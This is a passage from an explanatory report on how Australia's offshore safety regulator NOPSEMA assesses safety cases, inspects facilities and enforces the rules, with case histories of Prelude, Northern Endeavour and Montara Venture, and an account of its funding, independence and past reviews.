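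The government made the change to reduce paperwork, because many narrow technical revisions were coming due for their own periodic reviews. The change may also improve safety, because an operator that often revised parts of its case could, in principle, have put off a review of the whole facility for years.

In a five-yearly revision, NOPSEMA expects the operator to revisit the assumptions in its safety case and provide evidence of what experience has taught it about them. For an ageing production vessel, that could mean checking how much longer the structure can last given its corrosion, how often the crew needed the automatic shutdown systems, and how often parts of those systems failed.

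NOPSEMA can also request a revision at any time. It usually does so when an inspection or investigation finds a weakness in the safety case, or when the case no longer matches the facility. The request must give the grounds, the matters to cover and a deadline. The operator normally has 21 days to argue that NOPSEMA should change or withdraw the request. An operator that ignores the request commits an offence unless NOPSEMA has withdrawn it.

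### Inspection

Inspectors can test what assessors generally take on trust, namely that the operator's description of the facility is correct. NOPSEMA carried out 83 safety inspections in 2025. It had averaged about 108 a year from 2016 to 2019, then fell to 60 in 2021 and has done more each year since. (The 106 inspections in 2020 included special ones for COVID-19.)

In the 2025 levy figures, 89 of the 168 facilities were not pipelines. If each inspection covered one of those 89, NOPSEMA would have visited most of them about once a year. Actual coverage is harder to work out because inspectors can visit the same facility repeatedly or cover several in one inspection.

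Inspections also cover only a sample of a facility's operations. The visits in the three histories below lasted only a few days each, so inspectors need other information to decide where to look. Operators must report accidents and failures of critical controls. Under section 2.42A, they must also send a monthly report that includes any breaches of performance standards, such as a valve closing too slowly. Workers can contact NOPSEMA themselves, and it received 21 safety complaints in 2025.

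### Requests for revision and withdrawal of acceptance

NOPSEMA has rarely used the powers tied to the safety case itself. The table shows all its safety enforcement actions from 2016 to 2025.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Improvement notice, which requires a company to fix a breach | 85 |
| General direction, which orders a titleholder to take specified steps and can also apply to the operator | 25 |
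| Prohibition notice, which stops an activity that threatens people's safety | 12 |
| Request for a revised safety case | 11 |
| Notice of intent to withdraw acceptance | 3 |
| Prosecution brief | 3 |
| **Total** | **139** |

Requests for a revised case and notices of intent to withdraw acceptance make up 14 of the 139, or about 10 per cent. The figures have no category for acceptances that NOPSEMA withdrew, so they don't show whether any of the three notices led to a withdrawal.

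Section 2.37 allows NOPSEMA to withdraw acceptance if the operator has breached its safety duties under Schedule 3 of the Act, ignored an inspector's notice, or failed to submit a required revision. NOPSEMA can also withdraw acceptance after rejecting a revised case. Working contrary to the safety case isn't a separate ground for withdrawal, nor is finding a false statement in it. In most serious instances, though, the operator would probably also have breached a safety duty or failed to submit a revision.

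Before withdrawing its acceptance of a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator at least 30 days' notice with reasons, invite a written response, and consider anything the operator has done to fix the problem. If NOPSEMA then withdraws acceptance, the operator must make the facility safe and stop all activities. The operator can start again only after NOPSEMA accepts a new safety case.

NOPSEMA rarely uses this power, partly because it is slow and too broad for most problems. An inspector who finds a walkway about to collapse can't wait 30 days. Withdrawal would also seem to make repairs unlawful once the facility was safe, because maintenance requires a safety case in force. A prohibition notice allows NOPSEMA to stop production immediately while the crew continues repairs.

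### Prelude: three days without reliable power

Prelude, the only floating liquefied gas plant in NOPSEMA's levy figures, is 488 metres long and lies about 475 kilometres off Broome in Western Australia. LNG Prime's *Shell’s Prelude FLNG to remain offline after fire* dates its first cargo to June 2019.

Shell's accepted case is confidential, and neither NOPSEMA's investigation report nor its later order describes the case's claims about a loss of power. But every safety case has to provide for back-up power in an emergency, so NOPSEMA must have been satisfied with some plan for keeping Prelude's essential systems running.

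At about 10.40 pm on 2 December 2021, smoke appeared in a room containing battery back-up equipment. All 293 people on board reported to their emergency stations within 11 minutes. The crew began an emergency shutdown, during which the plant lost all power. They started one diesel generator within an hour and another within three, but the power kept failing for about three days.

According to NOPSEMA's investigators, an emergency generator cut out on 4 December, disabling the radios, the public address system and the general alarm. Helicopters on their way to Prelude had to turn back. Shell eventually took 58 people off by boat and 95 by helicopter. Workers said temperatures in the living quarters reached 40 to 45°C, and medics treated seven people for the effects of heat, four of them with intravenous fluids. Some people worked more than 30 hours at a stretch.

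The liquefied gas on board made the loss of power especially dangerous. Without heating, the very cold tanks were chilling the surrounding structure, which could eventually have failed catastrophically. The control systems were down, so the crew had to read tank pressures by hand. They also had to work from memory because they couldn't access the plant's drawings.

Shell reported the power loss to NOPSEMA within four hours. An inspector was in contact with the company at least once a day, and NOPSEMA inspectors were on board on 9 and 10 December. They found that the emergency was under control and that the crew's early decision to shut down and depressurise the plant had reduced the risk of a major accident.

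However, they concluded that the robustness of the power system was "inadequately understood". For example, they suggested that the fuel pumps for the emergency marine generators should run from the emergency switchboards, not from those of another set of generators. Some of the restart procedures were also inadequate, and the crew had relied on the manufacturers' experts, who happened to be on board. Unless Shell dealt with the potential failures of critical systems, the risk would not be ALARP.

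Prelude had also lost all its power generation in February 2020. Oil & Gas Journal's *NOPSEMA directs Prelude LNG to remain shut in* puts the resulting shutdown at 11 months. NOPSEMA inspected the plant because of the outage. The investigators of the 2021 failure set the earlier one aside because Shell had not reported failures of communications or other critical systems that time. But two total power failures in less than two years should have raised doubts about any claim that the plant could recover reliably.

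On 23 December, NOPSEMA's *Direction* (2021) required Shell to investigate the whole series of events and plan the necessary corrections. Shell could not resume production until it had demonstrated that the plant could safely recover essential power and that its safety systems would protect the crew. In effect, Shell had to make a short safety case for a single hazard, which both sides could now test against a real failure. Oil & Gas Journal's *NOPSEMA grants approval for Shell Prelude FLNG restart* (2022) reports that the regulator approved the restart about three months later, and NOPSEMA's register, *Published directions and notices*, marks the order as complied with.

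### *Northern Endeavour*: three years of warnings about corrosion

The *Northern Endeavour* was an ageing oil production vessel about 550 kilometres off Darwin. It had been producing since 1999, and its owner, Woodside, planned to stop production in late 2016 and then decommission the field. Instead, Woodside sold it to Northern Oil and Gas Australia (NOGA), a one-director company that was only a month old when it agreed to the purchase in September 2015. A NOGA subsidiary held the title and hired Upstream Production Solutions to operate the vessel and hold its safety case.

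The accepted safety case already described standards for repairing corrosion, but the vessel no longer met them. In *Direction Number 753* (2019), NOPSEMA eventually ordered that the central walkway, the cargo piping and the main pipe rack be repaired to those standards.

NOPSEMA noticed the problem early. The federal resources minister appointed Steve Walker to review the case, and his *Review of the Circumstances that Led to the Administration* (Walker, 2020) reports that corrosion was a focus of NOPSEMA's inspections from soon after the new companies took over in 2016. Upstream could not convince the inspectors that it had established how much corrosion there was, or that it had assessed and planned the repairs.

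NOPSEMA inspected more often and gradually took stronger action. In a little over three years, it issued two prohibition notices, three improvement notices and four general directions, and requested revised plans or safety cases four times. According to NOPSEMA's *Background Brief* (2019), the regulator issued one of the directions in April 2019 because the titleholder had not shown that it was committed to keeping an operator and a safety case in place while the vessel was in use.

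Two corrosion incidents around the start of July 2019 made the problem urgent. NOPSEMA's *Request for CC meeting* (2019), an internal note, records that a 5.7-kilogram object fell 5.9 metres, far enough to kill someone. A few days later, a support failed and the pipe it held slumped about 45 centimetres. Inspectors who investigated on 8 July could not rule out an immediate threat from more falling objects, a broken flare line (the pipe that takes gas away to be burned) or a structural collapse.

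On 10 July NOPSEMA prohibited production because, according to its *OHS Prohibition Notice*, Upstream was producing oil without enough assurance that safety-critical structures and equipment were sound. The direction ordering the repairs followed on 18 July.

The shutdown protected the crew but cut off the money for repairs. NOGA had no other source of production income and had not made a profit for four years. A lender provided more money in August, and inspectors who returned in September found considerable progress. But production was still at least six weeks away, and on 18 September NOPSEMA decided to keep its orders in force. NOGA went into voluntary administration on 20 September, and the federal government later took control of the vessel.

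Walker thought longer-term inspection planning might have helped NOPSEMA settle its concerns somewhat earlier. He also found a gap in the law. Upstream, the operator, had to carry out the safety case and depended on a contract with the titleholder for resources, but the titleholder had no legal duty to make sure Upstream could do the job. NOPSEMA could therefore accept a sound maintenance programme even if no one had shown that it would be funded.

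NOPSEMA had still not withdrawn its acceptance of the Northern Endeavour's safety case after three years of enforcement, the owner's collapse and the end of production. Oil & Gas Journal's *Northern Endeavour FPSO now an unmanned idle vessel in Timor Sea* reported that when the last crew left in 2020, NOPSEMA confirmed that the case allowed their removal.

### *Montara Venture*: missed inspections and overdue repairs

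Jadestone Energy now operates the *Montara Venture*, which stores and processes oil at the field where the 2009 blowout happened. Boiling Cold's *Regulator slams Jadestone Energy for dangerous corrosion in oil vessel off WA* explains that the vessel has a single hull, whereas more modern production vessels have double hulls to reduce the risk of a spill. This makes it especially important for Jadestone to find corrosion before it causes a hole. In the accepted safety case, the company had committed to inspecting the tanks and cargo piping at set intervals.

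On 17 June 2022 NOPSEMA learned of an oil spill from the vessel. A cargo tank had leaked through a crack measuring 30 millimetres, according to Marine Link (2023). Jadestone stopped production when the spill was detected, and three days later NOPSEMA (2022) prohibited a restart until the company had dealt with the structural problems. On 3 August crude oil leaked from another cargo tank into a ballast tank, which is meant to hold only water.

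This time NOPSEMA looked beyond the individual tanks. In *General Direction 1886*, issued that September, it concluded that Jadestone's system for managing the hull and tanks was "failing to identify and control structural integrity risks". Jadestone had to get an independent review. DNV, a classification society that sets and checks standards for ships, carried it out.

NOPSEMA inspected the vessel in early February 2023 and closed the direction on 8 February. NOPSEMA's *Report* (2023) records that production resumed on 21 March, with oil going into one cargo tank at first. Jadestone was to return each of the other tanks to service once it had shown that the tank was fit for use. In July it stopped production again after finding a defect between a cargo tank and a ballast tank. According to Offshore Engineer's *Jadestone Working to Restore Montara Venture FPSO Production* (2023), the company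 said the defect posed no safety or structural risk.

Just over two years later, inspectors again found that the system was not working. On 8 September 2025, NOPSEMA's *General Direction 2043* (2025) ordered Jadestone to bring its inspections back into line with the commitments in its safety case. Several tanks and other spaces had gone more than five years without the inspection required by the vessel's classification society, Lloyd's Register. Two of the cargo tanks had last had this inspection in 2018, so the next was due in 2023, the same year NOPSEMA let production resume.

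Many temporary repairs had also expired or were about to. Jadestone had been using such repairs, together with plans for more frequent inspections, to justify rating corrosion as less severe. NOPSEMA said this was not accepted practice, and that the industry norm was a permanent repair once corrosion damage exceeded 25 per cent. Several tanks had missed their ordinary inspections, so plans for more frequent ones seem a weak justification for a lower rating.

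Jadestone had 30 days to put extra protection for the crew in place, 60 days to submit a repair plan, and 90 days to assess the combined risk from all the defects and show that it was ALARP. An independent expert had to check the assessment. NOPSEMA required monthly progress reports until the work was finished. The direction did not itself order production to stop.

The 2022 direction had led to repairs, an outside review and a check by inspectors, but these showed only that the vessel was ready to restart in early 2023. Keeping it in good condition required years of inspections and permanent repairs, and Jadestone fell behind on them.

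### Could the assessors have caught these problems?

Closer assessment might have helped at Prelude. Total loss of power would have been a good topic for assessors to sample on a new kind of plant, and they could have used drawings to check which switchboard supplied the emergency generators' fuel pumps. But drawings alone could not have shown that the power would fail repeatedly as the crew reconnected the generators. Shell would have needed to test the recovery under realistic conditions, and NOPSEMA could have asked for the results.

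Assessors probably had much less chance of preventing the problems on the other two vessels, where the relevant promises (repair standards for the *Northern Endeavour* and inspection intervals for the *Montara Venture*) seem to have been good enough. An assessor can judge whether an interval is short enough and look at how well the company has kept its earlier commitments, but can't know whether the company will inspect a tank on time in three years or still have the money to repair it.

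These are three of the most serious cases on NOPSEMA's public record, so they don't show how often accepted safety cases go wrong. They also aren't simply failures of the regime, because nobody died in the incidents described here and NOPSEMA was willing to stop production at three expensive facilities. But those shutdowns came only after a power failure, falling steel and an oil spill, even though inspectors had known about the corrosion on the *Northern Endeavour* for three years.

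NOPSEMA could find missed commitments sooner by keeping a list of those with due dates in each accepted case, such as tank inspections, valve tests and the expiry of temporary repairs. Operators could then report each month any they had missed. They already have to report breaches of performance standards, but an overdue tank inspection may not count as one. With such a list, NOPSEMA could have asked about the *Montara Venture*'s two cargo tanks in 2023, when their inspections became overdue.

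## Who does the assessing, who pays for it, and how independent is it?

NOPSEMA's own staff assess safety cases, and levies on the offshore industry pay for most of their work. The resources minister cannot direct NOPSEMA's decision on a particular safety case, but does appoint its chief executive and approve its levy rates. NOPSEMA is therefore more independent in its individual decisions than in its leadership and funding.

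### The staff

At 30 June 2025, NOPSEMA had 202 approved positions and an average staffing level of 170.88, up from 158.6 a year earlier. The average counts part-time staff as fractions, so the gap of about 31 isn't an exact number of vacancies. NOPSEMA's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) reports that about 90 per cent of positions were filled. During the year, 41 people joined and 21 left.

These totals include lawyers, accountants and communications staff, and NOPSEMA's cost report doesn't list safety assessors separately. They would be hard to count separately anyway, because safety and environment specialists have worked in combined teams since January 2024. In 2024–25, safety accounted for 45 per cent of NOPSEMA's assessments and 55 per cent of its inspections. If two-thirds of the staff did technical work, which is a guess, and spent half their time on safety, that would be equivalent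 to about 57 people. NOPSEMA probably has several dozen safety specialists, but they don't spend all their time on safety cases, because their division also inspects facilities and enforces the rules.

Several of NOPSEMA's senior managers came from the companies it regulates. Graham Blair, the deputy chief executive who runs the division that assesses safety cases, worked for Shell for more than 20 years before joining in 2023. Cameron Grebe, the other deputy chief executive, held senior roles at BHP, Woodside and a Shell consultancy. The chief executive, Sue McCarrey, previously ran Australia's rail safety regulator. The assessors' backgrounds may differ from those of their managers.

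Hiring from industry is useful because someone who has helped run a gas plant is more likely to notice a hazard that a safety case leaves out. But former industry staff may also share the industry's blind spots, or go easy on a company they might want to work for again. Blair's division, for example, is responsible for assessing Shell's safety case for Prelude. NOPSEMA requires all employees to declare conflicts of interest before they start, and its most senior managers to declare their own and their families' interests every year. These declarations can deal with shareholdings and old friendships, but they don't correct blind spots such as assuming that a certain level of corrosion is normal.

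Dividing NOPSEMA's employee costs by its average staffing gives about A$256,000 per full-time position. This figure covers all ranks and includes benefits such as superannuation (retirement savings), so it isn't comparable with the salary an oil company would offer a senior engineer. NOPSEMA calls its pay packages "highly competitive", with employer superannuation contributions of 15.4 per cent and 25 days of annual leave. But it has to follow the federal public service's bargaining rules, which limit its ability to outbid an oil company. The Northern Territory had the same difficulty before Montara and ended up relying on one engineer. A national regulator can at least share its specialists across all the facilities it regulates.

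NOPSEMA is also looking at whether artificial intelligence could help its specialists assess submissions faster. Its 2025 *Summary of opportunities to improve productivity through actions and regulatory reform*, which two senior ministers requested, says that a person makes any final decision.

### What a safety case costs its operator each year

NOPSEMA spent A$53.0 million in 2024–25, 82 per cent of it on employees, and recorded A$61.9 million in levies. About A$3.8 million of the spending and A$3.9 million of the levies related to its separate role in offshore renewable energy.

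The safety case levy combines a facility amount, which depends on the type of facility, with a management-system amount, which covers the operator's safety management system. The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Regulatory Levies) Regulations 2022* (2022) rate each type of facility, from 1 for a small unattended platform to 25 for a floating liquefied natural gas plant. At the rates that applied from July 2024, the operator pays a facility amount of A$52,650 for each rating point.

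A floating production, storage and offloading vessel has a rating of 6, so its facility amount is 6 × A$52,650, or A$315,900. Adding the management-system amount of A$255,700 brings the total to A$571,600 a year, which the operator pays in quarterly instalments. Before the July 2024 increase, the annual total for the same vessel would have been A$505,900.

The table shows the levy for four types of facility, assuming that each is its operator's only one and works in NOPSEMA's waters all year.

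| Facility | Rating | Facility amount | Management-system amount | Annual levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating liquefied natural gas plant | 25 | A$1,316,250 | A$255,700 | A$1,571,950 |
| Floating production vessel | 6 | A$315,900 | A$255,700 | A$571,600 |
| Mobile drilling unit | 6 | A$315,900 | A$169,950 | A$485,850 |
| Unattended wellhead platform | 1 | A$52,650 | A$255,700 | A$308,350 |

An operator pays the management-system amount only once a year, however many of these facilities it runs. If the company with the production vessel also ran an unattended platform, the platform would add only A$52,650 to its bill. This makes sense if NOPSEMA examines much the same management system for both, but it means a small operator pays more per facility than a large one. Operators of drilling rigs and construction vessels get back part of the levy for days when the rig or vessel isn't working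 in NOPSEMA's waters.

The holder of a pipeline licence pays when NOPSEMA accepts a new safety case or a major revision, rather than every year. The charge for a simple pipeline with a rating of 1 would be A$105,300, made up of a A$21,000 facility amount and an A$84,300 management-system amount.

Operators also pay for investigations of accidents and dangerous occurrences once NOPSEMA's costs exceed A$30,000. An operator that thinks the bill is too high can pay for an independent expert, agreed with NOPSEMA, to check it.

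### Does NOPSEMA earn more by saying yes?

An operator owes the safety case levy only when it has a safety case in force, so NOPSEMA gets no levy from a new facility until it accepts the case. If NOPSEMA rejects the case for a new production vessel, it has done the assessment but doesn't receive the annual levy of A$571,600. The incentive to accept is more direct for pipelines, because NOPSEMA gets paid each time it accepts a major revision.

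The incentive is probably weak in practice. The levy for one production vessel is about 1 per cent of NOPSEMA's annual spending, and a rejected operator usually gets a second attempt, so a rejection is more likely to delay the payment than prevent it. If NOPSEMA rejects a revision for an existing platform, the old safety case stays in force and the operator still pays the levy. The government could remove the incentive by charging a fee when an operator submits a safety case, whatever the decision. The levy for environment plans already works this way, but it has a different weakness.

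### The shortfall that started with environment plans

Titleholders pay part of the environment plan levy when they submit a plan, and another part for each year the activity lasts. NOPSEMA's income therefore depends partly on how many plans they submit. After court decisions in 2022 and 2023 on whom titleholders must consult, they were less sure what an acceptable plan required. In 2023–24 they submitted fewer plans, and NOPSEMA took longer to accept the plans it had.

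The same uncertainty increased NOPSEMA's costs, because it needed more specialists in consultation with First Nations people and in cultural heritage. NOPSEMA's *Offshore Industry levies increase* (2024) gives this need and public service pay rises as reasons for raising all its petroleum levies by 13 per cent from July 2024.

| A$ million | 2023–24 actual | 2024–25 budget | 2024–25 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
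| Levies | 43.7 | 37.0 | 61.9 |
| Interest and other income | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Government funding | 9.2 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Spending | 47.0 | 62.1 | 53.0 |
| Surplus or deficit | 8.7 | −2.6 | 33.9 |

Levies fell A$3.3 million short of NOPSEMA's spending in 2023–24, but government funding more than covered the gap. NOPSEMA still expected to be short of money for three to five years, so the government gave it a A$20.0 million supplement in 2024–25.

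The forecast was far too pessimistic. Levies were 67 per cent above budget as companies did more work that affected safety and NOPSEMA cleared delayed environment plans. The budget had left out the 13 per cent increase, but including it would have raised the forecast only to about A$42 million. By the end of the year NOPSEMA had not spent any of the A$20 million, and would have had a surplus of A$13.9 million without it.

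NOPSEMA's levies can therefore raise enough money over several years but fall short in a single year. NOPSEMA says 86.2 per cent of its costs are fixed. It can't sensibly dismiss a cyclone-mooring expert in a quiet year and expect to find another when the next floating plant arrives. In 2024–25 it spent cautiously because it was unsure of its income, and recruitment delays helped keep spending A$9.1 million below budget. So court decisions about environment plans probably slowed hiring at NOPSEMA, which also decides on safety cases.

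The safety case levy is steadier because most of it doesn't depend on how many documents operators submit. Applying the July 2024 rates to the facilities that normally stay in one place gives facility amounts of roughly A$13 million to A$14 million a year, before any management-system amounts. This revenue would fall if platforms closed, but operators usually plan closures years ahead.

NOPSEMA has suggested basing its charges on titles instead, as the titles administrator does. That would be simpler and steadier, but the charges would less closely match the work each facility creates. It could also shift the cost of assessing drilling rigs from the rigs' operators to the titleholders that hire them. Another option is to keep the current levies and hold a reserve for bad years. NOPSEMA already has one, with A$77.8 million in cash at 30 June 2025, enough for nearly 18 months at that year's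 rate of spending.

### What the minister can and can't do

The Act gives all of NOPSEMA's legal powers to its chief executive, who may delegate them to senior staff with the minister's approval. The minister can issue written policy principles on how NOPSEMA does its work, but these can't cover its regulatory decisions. For example, the minister could not have used the principles to order NOPSEMA to let Shell restart production at Prelude.

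The minister has more influence over money. Regulations made by the Governor-General set the levies, so NOPSEMA can't raise its own rates (Australian Government, 2022). It has to justify any increase in a cost recovery statement, which the minister must approve. A government that disliked NOPSEMA's decisions could keep the regulator short of staff without interfering in the decisions themselves. The government's recent actions suggest it isn't doing this, since it approved the 13 per cent increase and provided A$20 million that NOPSEMA hasn't needed.

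The minister also tells NOPSEMA in writing what the government expects of it. In the latest *Statement of Expectations*, from November 2025, King (2025) says it is important that NOPSEMA "acts independently and objectively" and calls the safety of offshore workers paramount. She also expects it to consider the government's "productivity agenda", look for ways to reduce the burden of regulation, and provide evidence before it asks for higher levies.

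These expectations can conflict. Productivity could mean asking an operator for the same information once instead of twice, which would do no harm. It could also mean assessing fewer topics in each safety case. The legal criteria give NOPSEMA some protection, because it can't accept a case that fails one of them just to help productivity. But the criteria don't set how many specialists NOPSEMA must employ or how closely it must examine a case, and pressure to be quick could affect both without anyone interfering in a decision.

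NOPSEMA's position within the government adds to this concern. It is a separate legal body with its own bank accounts, but it still answers mainly to the resources minister, who also oversees the licensing of drilling and whose statement describes the resources sector as a key driver of the economy. The conflict of interest that Borthwick warned about partly remains.

### The advisory board, and who watches NOPSEMA

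NOPSEMA has an advisory board, whose members the minister appoints for up to three years. The board advises the chief executive on policy and strategy, and ministers on matters including NOPSEMA's performance. According to NOPSEMA, the chief executive must consider the board's advice, but the board can't direct NOPSEMA or decide on a safety case.

In its 2025 paper on productivity, NOPSEMA suggested that the government reconsider whether the board and the five-yearly independent review of NOPSEMA are needed at all. It argued that federal auditors, parliamentary committees, freedom of information requests and the courts already examine its work, often more frequently and in public.

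The argument has some merit, but none of these can easily replace a review by people who understand offshore safety. A court decides whether NOPSEMA followed the law, and a senator at a budget hearing is unlikely to ask whether it sampled the right accident in a safety case. The other scrutiny is also intermittent. In 2024–25 NOPSEMA attended three Senate budget hearings but faced no inquiry or review. The minister also expects NOPSEMA to tell the department before it takes part in a parliamentary inquiry, so that the government's approach is consistent. This makes parliament a less independent check on the government's handling of NOPSEMA.

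### Is NOPSEMA a single-purpose regulator?

NOPSEMA neither promotes the oil and gas industry nor grants titles to drill, so it is a single-purpose regulator in the sense that matters most for independence. But it does much more than decide on safety cases, and it no longer regulates only one industry. The table shows how its main activities were divided in 2024–25.

| Activity | Safety | Wells | Environment | Other |
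|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 218 | 114 | 81 | 68 |
| Inspections | 80 | 31 | 35 | 0 |
| Enforcement actions | 16 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Safety is the largest part of NOPSEMA's work, but its environmental role has grown, and it carried out 43 environmental inspections in 2025–26. NOPSEMA is also the Offshore Infrastructure Regulator, which regulates offshore renewable energy under a separate law. It started operational work in that role in late 2024 and approved its first management plan for a project in February 2025. This role accounted for about 7 per cent of NOPSEMA's spending in 2024–25.

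These duties overlap considerably, since a corroded pipe can threaten both the crew and the sea, and joint teams can inspect for both risks. But the duties also compete for the same managers and money, as the environment plan shortfall showed.

NOPSEMA now wants to expand further. It would prefer a single national regulator to handle all environmental, safety and integrity approvals for offshore oil, gas, carbon storage and renewable energy, and to administer titles as well. It also offers a second version that leaves titles with NOPTA, the separate titles administrator. For now, NOPTA still has its own levy, which the Minister for Resources raised separately in 2026.

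NOPSEMA presents its proposal as building on the Productivity Commission's 2009 review, but that review recommended keeping safety in a separate body. The version that includes titles would also reverse part of the 2012 reform. Administering titles is mostly record-keeping and advice, and ministers could keep the power to grant them, so the merged body wouldn't necessarily sell drilling rights. But it would have to serve companies that want titles processed quickly while also deciding whether their facilities are safe enough to run.

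Until 2010 one US federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated safety. After the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded that April and killed 11 people, the Department of the Interior broke the agency up. From October 2011 the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulated safety, while another bureau handled leasing. Both bureaus remained inside the department, so the safety bureau never had NOPSEMA's separate legal status. Reports in July 2026 described a merger of the safety bureau into a wider minerals agency. If that agency also handles leasing, the same managers will again be responsible for both leasing and safety.

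### Secret safety cases and public environment plans

Outsiders can hold NOPSEMA to account much more easily for its environmental decisions than for its safety decisions, because environment plans are public and safety cases aren't. The traditional owner who challenged Santos's Barossa drilling plan could compare what Santos had done with what the law required, but an outsider who suspected that Prelude's back-up power was inadequate could not have read Shell's argument that it was good enough.

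There are reasons to keep safety cases private. They can contain commercial secrets, and a detailed account of how a major accident could happen on a gas platform could help a saboteur. Offshore workers, who are most at risk, can read the safety case at their facility, and reforms in June 2025 strengthened the role and training of their health and safety representatives. But a worker who challenges a safety case may be challenging their own employer, while an outside campaigner would not be.

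The openness of the environment plan process led to the Barossa court cases, which affected companies well beyond that project and meant NOPSEMA had to spend much more time explaining what consultation involves. In early 2025 it sent a delegation to Darwin and the Tiwi Islands to explain its role to the Tiwi Land Council. But the litigation also exposed a mistake in how NOPSEMA applied the law, which it might otherwise have repeated in later decisions. If NOPSEMA is making a similar mistake about safety cases, outsiders are much less likely to find it.

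NOPSEMA could make safety cases more open without publishing them in full. Each operator could publish a summary of the major accidents it has considered, the main controls against them, and the standards it has promised to meet. The summary would leave out drawings and anything else useful to an attacker. Other operators, unions and independent engineers could then compare similar facilities and ask why one platform's list of accidents was shorter than another's.

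## What have reviews of the regulator found, and is offshore work safer?

Reviewers have repeatedly found NOPSEMA and its predecessor, NOPSA, to be competent, but several have criticised how the regulators assess safety cases and decide what to inspect. Offshore work has probably become safer since 2016, judging by the number of gas and oil leaks, but the figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to safety cases.

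### The duty to review the regulator

Section 695 of the Act requires the resources minister to order a review of the regulator's operations at fixed intervals. According to the Australian Government's *Final Government Response* (2012) to a review of NOPSA, that agency's reviews came every three years. NOPSEMA's first review covered the three years from January 2012, and each later one covers five years.

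Reviewers have to assess how effective the regulator has been in "bringing about improvements" in the health and safety of offshore workers. For NOPSEMA, they must also consider structural integrity and environmental management. Judging effectiveness is much harder than checking whether staff follow their procedures, because reviewers must estimate what would have happened without the regulator.

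The table lists the reviews since 2011, along with an audit that the Act did not require.

| Review | Reviewer | Recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 review of NOPSA | Three-person panel | 20 | Government accepted all, one only in principle |
| 2013–14 audit of NOPSEMA | Australian National Audit Office | 3 | NOPSEMA agreed with most only in part |
| 2015 review of NOPSEMA | Expert panel | 16 | Government accepted 15 and noted one |
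| 2020 review of NOPSEMA | Deloitte | 31 | Government promised one for 2021 |

On this timetable, a review of the years 2020 to 2024 would have begun in 2025. The *Independent reviews* page on NOPSEMA's website lists no operational review after 2020 and still gives the due date of the government's response to that review as "later in 2021". The page may be out of date. But NOPSEMA suggested in 2025 that the government reconsider whether these reviews are needed, so it would be useful to know whether the latest one has started.

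### What the early reviewers asked for

The 2008 review of NOPSA found that the regulator had too few options between persuading a company and prosecuting it, and several later reports repeated this finding. New civil penalties took effect in 2014.

Kym Bills and David Agostini examined offshore regulation after the Varanus Island explosion. In 2009 they wanted NOPSA to help operators more before they submitted a safety case, and they recommended a formal plan for supporting each operator. NOPSEMA's current engagement plans originate from that recommendation. Bills and Agostini also wanted the regulations to let assessors consider an operator's safety culture, leadership, past record, motivation and current capacity when deciding on a safety case.

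The government accepted the recommendation on culture only in part. NOPSA asked about 300 offshore workers how their companies managed major hazards, covering every offshore processing facility at least once. The results were generally similar to international surveys, except that Australia did worse on training. NOPSA also sent most of its inspectors on a course about human factors, meaning how people's behaviour and working conditions affect safety. These steps helped it understand safety culture across the industry, but poor culture did not become a separate reason to reject a company's safety case.

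A panel led by Chris Raper reviewed NOPSA in 2011 and concluded that it was a respected and competent regulator, but that Australia's offshore safety record substantially lagged the world's best. The panel thought the gap was unlikely to close unless the companies themselves developed better safety cultures.

Several of the panel's recommendations were about safety cases. It wanted NOPSA to run workshops for operators and the consultants who write safety cases, and to check periodically that different inspectors were making consistent decisions. It also asked NOPSA to tell the industry why it would not consider a second submission until it had decided on the first. The government agreed, but NOPSEMA's 2025 assessment policy still doesn't give the reason.

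The panel also recommended a design notification scheme like Britain's. The government accepted this in 2012 and planned to finish the work by June 2013, but notification became compulsory only in June 2025, and companies built or designed facilities throughout those 12 years.

The government has also been slow to change how NOPSEMA charges for assessments. The panel suggested that NOPSEMA recover the cost of assessing safety cases that fail or that operators withdraw. The government accepted this in principle, noting that some companies submit a case while bidding for work and use it only if they win the contract. But the annual levy still depends on a safety case being accepted.

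### The auditors and the fixed inspection schedule

The Australian National Audit Office examined NOPSEMA in 2013 and 2014. Its auditors analysed a sample of 334 regulatory actions, including 113 assessments, and watched some of the regulator's work. They concluded that NOPSEMA had a sound framework for regulating the industry but needed to improve parts of its management.

NOPSEMA had asked for further information or a resubmission in 51 per cent of the safety assessments the auditors sampled, compared with 42 per cent for well plans and 88 per cent for environment plans. The auditors were concerned mainly about costly delays and whether NOPSEMA had made its requirements clear to operators. But the 51 per cent figure is also evidence that assessors did not simply approve what they received. If NOPSEMA made such requests about as often in later years, when about 17 per cent of completed assessments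 fell short of acceptance, operators must have fixed many of the problems before it made a decision.

The auditors' most important criticism was that NOPSEMA inspected every normally attended facility twice a year regardless of its safety record, even though it planned its inspections of wells and environmental activities according to risk. They wanted it to spend more time on the facilities with the highest risk.

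NOPSA had adopted the twice-yearly target because of the 2009 inquiry. Bills and Agostini had recommended more frequent inspections, with an average of two visits a year and more where a facility's risk justified it. A few years later, the auditors complained that the schedule was too rigid. The two views are compatible if twice a year is the minimum, but the auditors thought NOPSEMA could also visit the best-run facilities less often.

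The auditors found delays after inspections too. In a sample of 25 safety inspections, NOPSEMA took an average of 43 days to issue its report, against a target of 20. Companies completed the required work late for 10 of the 26 improvement notices the auditors checked. None of the 13 investigations they sampled included the review of lessons learnt that NOPSEMA's procedures required.

NOPSEMA objected that the auditors had no petroleum experience and "may have found it challenging to comprehend" this kind of regulation. The auditors replied that they had worked hard to understand it. Their inexperience would matter if they had criticised NOPSEMA's engineering judgement, for example by saying that an assessor had accepted a weak fire analysis, but nobody needs petroleum experience to see that a report is 23 days late. The audit is fairly good evidence of whether NOPSEMA followed its procedures,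 but much weaker evidence of whether it accepted the right safety cases.

### The 2015 and 2020 reviews

The 2015 panel found NOPSEMA to be "demonstrating the characteristics of an effective regulator". The government supported all 26 of its findings.

The consulting firm Deloitte carried out the next review, which appeared as the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *2020 Statutory Review* (2021). Deloitte interviewed NOPSEMA's managers and outside groups, surveyed people who dealt with the regulator, ran an industry workshop, read internal documents and sat in on a meeting of the Compliance Committee. Deloitte generally did not verify what people told it. The review covered 2015 to 2019, with some attention to 2020.

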